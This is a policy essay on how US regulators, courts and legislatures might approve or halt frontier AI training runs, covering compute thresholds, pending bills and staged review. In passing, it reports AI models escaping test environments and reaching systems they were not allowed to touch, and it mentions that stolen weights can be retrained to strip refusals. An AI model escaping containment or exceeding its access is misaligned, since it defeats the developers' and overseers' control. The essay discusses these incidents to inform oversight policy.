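# Dividing authority over large AI training runs among regulators, courts and legislatures

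## What it means to approve a training run, and who can do so today

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that sets the weights, which start at random values. The firm's computers feed the model a batch of text or other data, measure how badly it predicted what came next, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Later stages change the same weights. Fine-tuning continues the process on chosen examples, while in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. These later stages also count as training because they can be large computations themselves. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models.

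Developers publish little about the resources a training run uses, but Meta released figures for Llama 3.1, its 2024 model. The largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations on up to 16,384 chips. Meta counted about 31 million chip-hours, or eleven weeks with all the chips running continuously. Assuming a rental price of two to three dollars per chip-hour, which is fair for that year, the computation cost roughly $60 million to $90 million, excluding salaries and abandoned experiments. Sam Altman of OpenAI said GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks such figures, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would pass a billion dollars by 2027.

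Only a few firms can pay for this. In the United States, as in most countries, they can start without asking anyone in government.

### Four acts a law could control

"Approving a training run" could mean controlling whether a firm starts the run, continues it, uses the model internally, or releases it to others. An official would have to examine quite different things in each case.

Before a training run starts, an official would be judging the firm's plan, because there is no model to examine yet. The plan would cover the amount of computation, the data, the tests the firm intends to carry out and the security around the weights.

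During a run, the firm periodically saves copies of the partly trained weights, called checkpoints, which both the firm and an outside tester can try out. Pausing is technically routine. Meta's engineers recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of the Llama run, most of them unplanned, and resumed from a checkpoint each time. But at the rental prices above, leaving 16,384 chips idle costs about a million dollars a day.

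Internal use begins when the firm's own staff start using the model, for instance to write code or do research on the next model. This can happen without customers knowing that the model exists.

A firm can release a model to varying degrees. It can give the model to a few chosen partners, sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to copy. In the first two cases it can later withdraw access if it kept the weights to itself, but it cannot withdraw weights it has published.

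Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, went through several of these stages publicly. Forrest (2026) recounts in *When Models are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that Anthropic reported the model had found security flaws in every operating system and every browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 20 organizations, and later to about 150. A law that covered only general public release would not have applied to any of this.

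### Why act before release, and why not

The simplest argument for acting early is that a firm cannot take back some releases. Forrest, a lawyer, argues that action after the fact will not always work, particularly with open-source models or where outsiders already have the weights. But that only justifies a check at release. Justifying an earlier check requires some reason to think that a model can do harm while nobody outside the firm has access to it.

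Theft is one such reason, because the weights can be copied from the first checkpoint onward. A thief escapes every restriction the firm places on its customers, and with further training can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A release license does not prevent such theft. Security has to be in place before there is anything worth stealing, so the start of the run is a natural time to check it.

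A firm can also use a model internally, running many copies at once on its own research, including the design of a successor. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. If the danger comes from internal use, a release rule comes late, and it may never apply, since a firm could keep its best model for itself.

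The remaining worry is loss of control, in which a model does things its developer did not intend and cannot readily stop. Forrest describes a test in which Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to try to escape a secure environment. It escaped, then emailed one of its developers to say so. Because Anthropic had asked for the escape, the test is better evidence that the model can escape than that it is inclined to. Representative Erin Houchin described a more troubling case in July, in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). She said an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. Both incidents happened while a developer was testing a working model, so they are a good argument for overseeing testing and internal use,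 but a weaker one for requiring permission to start a training run.

The main objection to control at the start of training is that nobody yet knows enough about what the model will be able to do. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as they add computation, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities will appear, or when. Anthropic learned how good Mythos Preview was at finding security flaws by testing the model. An official reading the plan beforehand would presumably have seen a large number of operations and little to suggest that the model would find flaws in browsers. An agency in that position may approve nearly everything, or delay useful work by refusing runs on speculation.

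The objection is serious, but it does not apply equally to everything. An inspector can check a data center's security on the first day, regardless of what the model will be able to do. A decision about whether to continue training can draw on tests of a checkpoint, which provide some evidence, though not proof, of what the finished model will be like.

### What agencies, courts and legislatures ordinarily do

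An agency is a public body that has only the powers a statute gives it. It employs specialists and, where its statute allows, can write detailed rules, demand documents, inspect premises, grant or refuse licenses and impose penalties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a company may operate a reactor, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether it may sell a new drug. An agency can act before any harm occurs, which courts seldom do.

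A court acts only when somebody brings a case. A firm that fails to get a license can ask judges to decide whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. Sometimes a person whom an approval would harm can do the same. Judges do not normally repeat the technical assessment. In some schemes, though, the government must persuade a judge before it acts, as with a search warrant.

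The legislature writes the statute that sets out which conduct needs permission, who gives it, by what test, and what happens to a firm that goes ahead without it. Afterwards it controls the agency's budget, questions its officials in hearings and can amend the law. It rarely decides individual cases. Its members have little time for technical detail, and building a majority can take years.

### What US law provides in December 2026

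No US federal statute was written to give regulators, courts or legislatures the power to approve or refuse a training run. In June, Forrest described federal policy as consisting of executive orders, a national security memorandum and export-control directives, with no overarching set of regulations. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets binding duties for the largest models.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which required firms to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones. Firms did not have to wait for an answer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the federal government largely stayed out of the matter for more than a year. Then, on May 5, 2026, according to EY, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation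 (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements with several developers for access to their models before release.

A month later, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. All of these steps are optional for the developer. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify on the basis that it could help someone make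 a pathogen.

The agencies had 60 days to design this framework. On September 9, a group of advocates was still urging the President to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the development or release of models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority for a licensing scheme, whether for training or for release. Officials had at one stage compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", and Tech Policy Press reads the final text as forbidding that approach, but the provision only declines to authorize it. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already hold under statute, and an executive order cannot stop Congress from enacting a license. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control rules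 to restrict two Anthropic models already on the market.

The other instrument is the White House Accord of September 29, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

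The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies accepted those reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

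The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that one purpose of the controls is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". So the Accord is relevant to models that only the firm uses, and perhaps to some still in training. But it gives nobody outside the firm the power to refuse approval. The administration has considered giving the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

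California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding frontier-AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A firm can meet duties of that kind without getting anyone's approval to train a model.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that were drawing most of the attention in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), would require approval before a firm releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external use, and would let CAISI limit the rate at which capabilities grow or the inputs to development. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy,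 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on reports and private verifiers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised it.

Other proposals are less far along, or narrower. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their own successors. In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to pause AI development. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed making federal testing a condition of deployment in 2025, were then pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Anthropic has circulated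 its own draft bill, which it promised to revise after criticism described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In September, Gold's sources thought only one bill could pass before 2027, a draft by Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). They also wanted a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

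Few of these measures reach back as far as training:

| Measure | Status | Earliest act it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2 | In force, voluntary for firms | Release to trusted partners; a firm may ask for a designation earlier |
| White House Accord | In force, voluntary | Internal use, through the firm's own controls |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | Release, through a license |
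| FRONTIER Act | In committee, under revision | Internal use, through reports of catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Training, through bounds on capability growth or inputs |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Proposed | Training, through monitoring only |
| Sanders pause bill | Planned as of September | Training, through a general halt |

The entry for the FRONTIER Act follows the July version, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) summarized it.

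Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress that Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which is enough time for seven consecutive training runs as long as Llama 3.1's.

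## Deciding which training runs need approval, and at what stage

A law that requires approval for some training runs needs a trigger that determines which runs or firms it covers. The trigger could be the amount of computation, the developer's size or spending, the model's capabilities, or some combination. If a firm needs approval before training, it has to know whether the law covers it before there is a model to test.

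Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes approving AI models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Salvador supports using computation to decide which training runs need approval, noting that a firm can estimate it before development begins, that outsiders can verify it, and that it correlates with risk. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating dangerous abilities themselves would be more direct, but uses computation as a stand-in because developers often discover those abilities only after training, or even after release. In December 2026, it became much less clear how good a stand-in computation still is.

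### The FRONTIER Act's coverage rules

The FRONTIER Act does not make anyone ask permission to train, but somebody drafting a licensing law could easily start from its definitions. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A firm becomes a frontier developer once it has trained such a model or started to. Richer firms have further duties, which the Office of Rep. Trahan summarizes:

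| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
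| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an independent verifier |

A firm must exceed both amounts to enter a tier. So a laboratory that spends $5 billion on AI and sells almost nothing stays out of the "large" tier, and need not report catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. This exemption seems misplaced, because a firm without customers is the most likely to keep a powerful model to itself.

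The definition is also a poor fit for approval in advance, because it describes a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. That leaves room to argue about whether it covers a run that hasn't yet reached that threshold. A licensing law would need wording that avoids this argument, like that in SB 53, California's 2025 frontier law. SB 53's definition, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, covers a developer that has started training and "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold.

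Under section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. The section does not authorize lowering them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and determine "whether an increase is warranted".

This is hard to reconcile with the criteria in the same section. The official has to set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If the official concluded that dangerous models could now be trained with only half of 10^26 operations, the criteria would support a lower threshold, but the official could not adopt it unless Congress amended the act.

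The one-way rule makes sense if every firm's training runs are growing, because a fixed threshold would soon catch ordinary models, and raising it spares their developers the paperwork. Belfield, for example, expects the threshold to rise over time so that it keeps affecting only a small number of frontier systems. But a threshold meant to follow the largest runs has a different purpose from one meant to catch any model above a given level of danger, which has to fall as algorithms improve.

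### How a fixed line drifts

Take a cluster of 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the peak speed of the chips Meta used for Llama 3.1. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieve 40% of that peak. Over 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds, the run performs

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

The run crosses the threshold on its 58th day, so a firm that stops after 57 days stays below it, with a model that is probably almost as good. Even an honest firm may not know in advance whether its run will cross the threshold. Meta reported utilization between 38% and 43% for Llama 3.1. With everything else in the example unchanged, 38% gives 9.9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and 43% gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it.

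Better methods cause a larger problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a firm could match the model in the example a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, less than half of what Llama 3.1 took, and the same cluster would finish in ten days. Over the two years between reviews under the FRONTIER Act, the number of operations needed would fall to about 2.9 × 10^24.

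Such estimates vary a lot. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, the requirement after one year is still 6.2 × 10^25. Even so, the foundation, which likes SB 53's narrow scope, warns that the law's fixed threshold will eventually miss powerful models trained with less computation while still flagging older, inefficient ones.

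Anthropic's figures suggest that this has already happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Counting those stages, as the FRONTIER Act does, would therefore not bring these models up to 10^26 operations.

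Under the bill, one model above the line is enough to make its developer a frontier developer. Kaplan said only "most", so some of Anthropic's models may have exceeded it. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having done so. If so, Anthropic would have to write a safety framework and submit to audits. But the framework need only cover the firm's *frontier models*, and only their releases require a published report. Under the July text, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without applying the framework to them or publishing reports. The bill's emergency power also covers only frontier models. A competitor that kept every run below 10^26 would be exempt from the act altogether, however capable its models were.

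DeepSeek is one such competitor. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, did not cover DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

Computation can still serve as a trigger for approval. Replying to the gloomier comments in the thread, Nesov argues that what matters is how much computation the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that the most capable models still require a great deal of computation. However, a threshold of 10^26 no longer leaves any margin for further gains in efficiency, and a law that takes two years to pass and another year to implement needs a good deal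 of margin.

The obvious fix is to allow the threshold to be raised or lowered. SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with a board's approval. SB 53 more cautiously leaves the decision to legislators. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* directs the Department of Technology to send the legislature yearly recommendations, starting by January 1, 2027, on "whether and how" to update the definitions. The department can recommend a lower threshold, but only the legislature can enact it. Efficiency is improving sixfold a year, so even during a six-month delay, the computation needed to reach a given capability would fall by more than half.

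### Triggers based on size or ability

Auditors already check firms' spending and revenue, and better algorithms don't change whether a company counts as large. But these figures describe the firm, not the training run. A size trigger alone would put a large company's translation model through the same review as its frontier model, and would miss a small company that had found a much cheaper way to train. SB 53 uses annual revenue above $500 million to decide which frontier developers carry heavier duties, which is a more sensible use of a size test than deciding which runs are dangerous.

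A capability trigger is based directly on the danger a model poses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as enabling people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon, and then test for them. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the key steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Testing provides far better evidence of danger than a count of operations, but it is slow and requires a working model.

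Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the different objection that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do, so a ten-point jump on a benchmark may reflect a large improvement or a trivial one. This is a serious problem for a rule that limits how *fast* ability may grow, as the SAFE AI Act draft would allow, because such a rule needs something close to equal steps. The objection is much weaker against a rule that applies once a model can do a named dangerous thing, which needs only a pass mark, though people will still argue about the test.

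Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. As a basis for limits on training, it falls somewhere between computation and ability. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor their models has reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan, responding to the proposal, considers loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Firms can measure loss throughout pretraining, and it immediately reflects the use of a more efficient algorithm. But it doesn't include the effects of reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of what they can do in science and coding. A regulator would also have to specify the text on which firms measure loss, and keep that text out of their training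 data.

A rule that combines several tests can cover many firms or few, depending on whether the drafter joins the tests with "or" or "and". The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, has size tests that include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than 500 AI staff and training above 10^26 operations. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a company would have to meet size thresholds *and* have systems above a capability threshold set by a new commission. Each test added with "and" exempts more firms. Requiring a capability test also means that regulators can apply the rule before training only by forecasting what the system will be able to do.

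Prior approval would work better if either of two tests could trigger a review. A run would need review if it passed a computation threshold, or if the firm forecast that the model would match those the agency already reviews. A minimum level of spending could exempt universities. Salvador's scheme goes partway toward such a rule, since the agency could cover a run slightly below 10^26 operations, or one well below it with an unusual design. Firms would be less certain whether they were covered, but they could find out by asking the agency before committing the chips.

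### Before the run starts

A trigger determines only whether the government reviews a training run. Under staged review, officials examine the model at several points in its development, so they decide each question when they have some evidence about it. California's government is moving toward this approach. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Salvador and Belfield describe staged review in more detail.

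Both begin with notice. The firm reports how much computation it plans to use, and a sensible form would also cover where, when and on which chips. The agency learns what is coming and can justify asking for more information, but it can't justify a refusal on this basis, because a large number of operations is not evidence of harm. Since giving notice takes little effort, a legislature could require it at a much lower level of computation than approval, perhaps the 10^25 operations at which the European Union's strictest duties presumptively begin. The firm in the example would then not need to guess its utilization to within a few percent, and the agency would not be surprised if a model crossed the approval threshold during later reinforcement learning.

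The next step is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Belfield borrows the idea from nuclear power, where operators must make such a case to build and run a plant. For a training run, the overall claim might be that the firm can train the model and store its weights without an unacceptable chance of catastrophe. Narrower claims would have to support it: that the model will probably not acquire certain abilities before a given checkpoint, that the planned tests will reveal those abilities if it does, that thieves of a stated level of skill could not take the weights, and that a model practicing on computer tasks could not get out and reach other systems. Models have done the last of these in dozens of recent incidents, by the Governor of California's count.

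The evidence for these claims varies widely in quality. Inspectors can test the security directly, and engineers can attack the software meant to contain the model, perhaps using the firm's previous model. The claim about future abilities has the weakest support because it depends on extrapolating from smaller models.

Salvador relies most on that weakest claim. The application for training authorization would contain the model's design and data, a timeline of computation, safety measures, the security of each site, and predicted test scores at successive checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each. Officials would scrutinize the predictions most closely. Salvador argues that firms would have reason to predict honestly because a high forecast obliges them to pay for stronger security and a low one risks a pause partway through training. But the schematic also allows wide ranges for particularly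 novel models. Officials most need information about those runs, and they would learn very little from a prediction with a wide enough range.

So a forecast alone is poor grounds for refusal, but it becomes better grounds when combined with something the agency can inspect. If the firm itself forecasts that a foreign intelligence service would find the finished model worth stealing, and the data center can keep out only ordinary criminals, the agency can refuse without claiming to know more than the firm does. It can also refuse if the firm has no plan for testing checkpoints or no reliable way to halt the run.

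Belfield's account shows that even the security test can be hard to meet. RAND, a research institute, defines five levels of protection for model weights, and the middle one would probably defeat cybercrime syndicates and insiders. In 2024 no company had reached it. An agency that required that level then would have stopped every frontier run in the country. That moratorium might have been justified, but legislators who want one should write it into the statute instead of leaving it to a security standard. Salvador suggests certifying data centers separately, up to a stated security level, so that most firms could deal with the security test long before they applied to train a model.

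### Approval with conditions, and the nuclear precedent

Approval before training can only be provisional. Salvador's training authorization would specify the amount of computation, the permitted data centers, the safety measures and the expected results at each checkpoint. The firm could start training but would have no right to use or sell the resulting model.

For decades, American nuclear law required permission for a reactor in two steps, and nearly every reactor now running in the United States was approved this way. The company first applied for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis, and years later for an operating license with a final one. Under section 50.35 of its rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could grant the construction permit while some safety questions remained open. The company had to identify those questions, have a research program to answer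 them, and give reasonable assurance that it would resolve them before it finished building.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld an early version of the arrangement for a reactor near Detroit. The majority relied on the regulator's duty to decide the second question without considering how much the company had spent. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that this was unrealistic because momentum would be on the company's side once it had invested millions.

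When final approval comes after construction, a company can also finish a plant that it never gets to use. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham nuclear plant in the 1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion. A dispute over how to evacuate the area delayed the full-power license until 1989. By then the company had agreed to close the plant, which never operated commercially. That same year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined license, which settles most questions before construction and lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass.

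An AI agency would meet Douglas's problem in a milder form. At two to three dollars per chip-hour, the 72 million chip-hours in the example would cost between $144 million and $216 million. Refusing approval after the run would waste that money, though a reactor costs far more. The combined license seems fairer to the firm, which knows the tests in advance. But someone must be able to list the right tests, and engineers can do that much more confidently for a familiar reactor design than for a model whose abilities nobody has seen. The two-step version therefore fits AI better for now. AI is also easier to check partway through, because officials can test a half-trained model by asking it questions but cannot switch on a half-built reactor to see how it behaves.

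### Checkpoints during training

In Salvador's scheme, the firm tests the model at many points during the run and compares the results with its forecast. If a result falls outside the tolerance range, the firm must revise the forecast. If the revised forecast points to a much more capable model, the firm must raise its security to match. A review board of outside experts and agency officials can order a pause in extreme cases, for example when the model already equals the best in the world a third of the way through the run and is still expected to improve substantially. The board can also pause a run if the new forecast would probably not have won authorization.

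Testing need not be very expensive. Salvador proposes running cheap tests very often, larger ones less often and the full set at regular intervals. Testers can work on a copy of the checkpoint while training continues, so the chips stop only if somebody orders a pause. In the example, each day of a pause costs between $2.4 million and $3.6 million.

Deciding when to test is harder. Salvador notes that a model fresh from pretraining follows instructions poorly and will look less able than it is, so testers must give it some fine-tuning first. Even then, they learn little about what reinforcement learning will add. A schedule based only on the number of operations might put nearly all its checkpoints in pretraining and leave reinforcement learning, the most informative period, untested. It would be better to require a test at the end of pretraining and at intervals during reinforcement learning,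 however little computation each interval used.

An agency can more easily justify refusing to let a run continue than refusing to let it start, because by mid-run it has measurements of the model to compare with limits the firm proposed. The grounds are clearest when the model's results are well above the authorized range and the firm lacks the security to match, when the model has escaped its training environment, or when the firm has failed to do the tests. An unexpectedly high score alone is a less clear reason, because the model may have improved faster than expected at something harmless.

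### Internal use

Neither Salvador nor Belfield requires a separate approval before internal use. Belfield's phases go from security and data-center audits to release. Salvador's certificate covers whatever use the firm applies for, which may be purely internal, and the schematic treats undeclared internal use as a violation to detect. The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice to the firm, whose published framework must describe how it decides whether to use a model internally. Because firms now rely heavily on their own models for research, a staged law written today would need an explicit decision at the internal-use stage.

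The evidence would concern the firm's organization as much as the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: how much of the research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. An agency could ask for all three. It might refuse approval, or limit the model to a few supervised projects, if agents were changing the firm's systems and no one could review or reverse the changes. California's recommendations go further and include a power to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. A cap would give the agency a simple ground for refusal, provided someone could measure how much AI was being used this way.

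An outside evaluator's recent experience suggests that this will be difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A regulator with legal powers and secure premises could avoid this problem, since it would not have to publish what it read. But it would still have to interpret the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organizations very uncertain about what it meant.

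It is also hard to define when use begins, because engineers start trying out checkpoints early in the run and testing gradually becomes use. One workable line would be when the model's output first goes into systems the firm relies on, including the code and data for its next model.

### Release

By the time a firm wants to release a model, the agency can have the results of every known test. Salvador proposes that the agency and the firm use the months of training to draw up a list of requirements specific to the model and a plan of experiments to show that it meets each one. The agency would refuse to approve the release if the model failed any requirement. Under Belfield's proposal, a refusal is less final, since the regulator could send the firm back to run more tests, add safeguards or retrain the model.

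The aviation rules that Salvador takes as a template are exact. Emergency lights must stay on for at least ten minutes after a landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard code. Salvador admits that for AI, a long list of precise tests can look like proof of safety while missing the danger that matters, and suggests that early lists rely more on broad principles. Broad principles give officials room to respond to something new, but they also give a disappointed firm more to argue about in court.

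The choice of standard matters at least as much as the choice of tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verifiers judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. As a test for release, this would allow a sufficiently useful model through despite considerable risk. Salvador's requirements set a minimum that a model must meet however useful it is. A legislature could use both, setting a fixed minimum for the worst harms and weighing benefits against risks for models that meet it.

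It could also make the standard depend on the kind of release, and demand the strongest evidence before a firm publishes the weights, since the firm cannot take them back. The FRONTIER Act counts publishing the weights of an existing model, or giving users a new way to fine-tune it, as a "substantial modification" if the change makes a new risk assessment necessary. A licensing law could use the same definition to decide when an approved model needs approval again.

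## Choosing who must act first and what happens if nobody acts

An agency can test every checkpoint and still be unable to stop a training run. Its power to stop one depends largely on two rules in the statute. The first sets the default outcome, which is what happens to the run if the public bodies do nothing. The second assigns the burden of proof, which is the duty to convince whoever decides, to either the firm or the government.

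These rules matter a great deal here because the American system of checks and balances developed to restrain the government. Before the government can imprison someone, the legislature must have made the conduct a crime, a prosecutor must bring charges and, at a trial, a jury must convict. If any of them declines, the person goes free. The same structure would protect a training run. Suppose a firm may train any model until the government stops it, and legislators who fear abuse require the agency to get a cabinet secretary's consent and a judge's approval before ordering a halt. Both requirements make an unjustified halt less likely, but they also create two more ways for a dangerous run to continue, because training goes on while the officials disagree or one of them has yet to decide.

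If the firm needs permission before it starts, extra checks have the opposite effect, since each additional approval makes it harder to begin. So before deciding how many bodies should have a say, a drafter needs to decide what happens if one of them doesn't respond.

### Three ways to set the default

| Design | First move | If no public body acts | Who must convince whom | US example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
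| Prior approval | Firm applies | The run does not start | Firm must convince the agency | New drugs |
| Notice and wait | Firm announces its plan | The run starts when the wait ends | Government must convince a court | Large mergers |
| Free action subject to later orders | Firm starts | The run continues | Government must justify its order if challenged | Most frontier AI |

The default outcome when nobody acts and the burden of proof usually favor the same side, but they don't have to. A statute could let a training run begin if the agency doesn't object within 30 days, but require the firm to prove its case if the agency does object.

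Moving the burden of proof may also achieve less than its supporters expect. Suppose everyone who has seen the evidence puts the chance that a model is catastrophically dangerous at one in ten. The training run would go ahead whoever had the burden, because the government could not show that danger is more likely than not, and the firm could show that safety is. For rare and very severe harms, a statute has to specify how small the chance of harm must be, as well as who has to prove it.

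### Drug approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must test it, send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the core of this system as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The veto improves the testing because a company runs more experiments when it must satisfy an agency stricter than its own management, and a company with other drugs in development also wants the agency to think well of it.

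Drug companies often leave promised studies unfinished once they have approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which counted 85 commitments to further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them. The FDA can take a drug off the market, but that threat evidently did not get most of the work finished. Legislators should expect a similar result if they let a firm release a model before completing its safety tests.

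For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA first takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It then aims to decide within six months for priority drugs and ten months for standard ones, so the company waits about eight months or a year in total. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, the agency met those goals for 38 of 40 priority applications from fiscal 2024 and 27 of 29 standard ones, with four more standard applications still pending.

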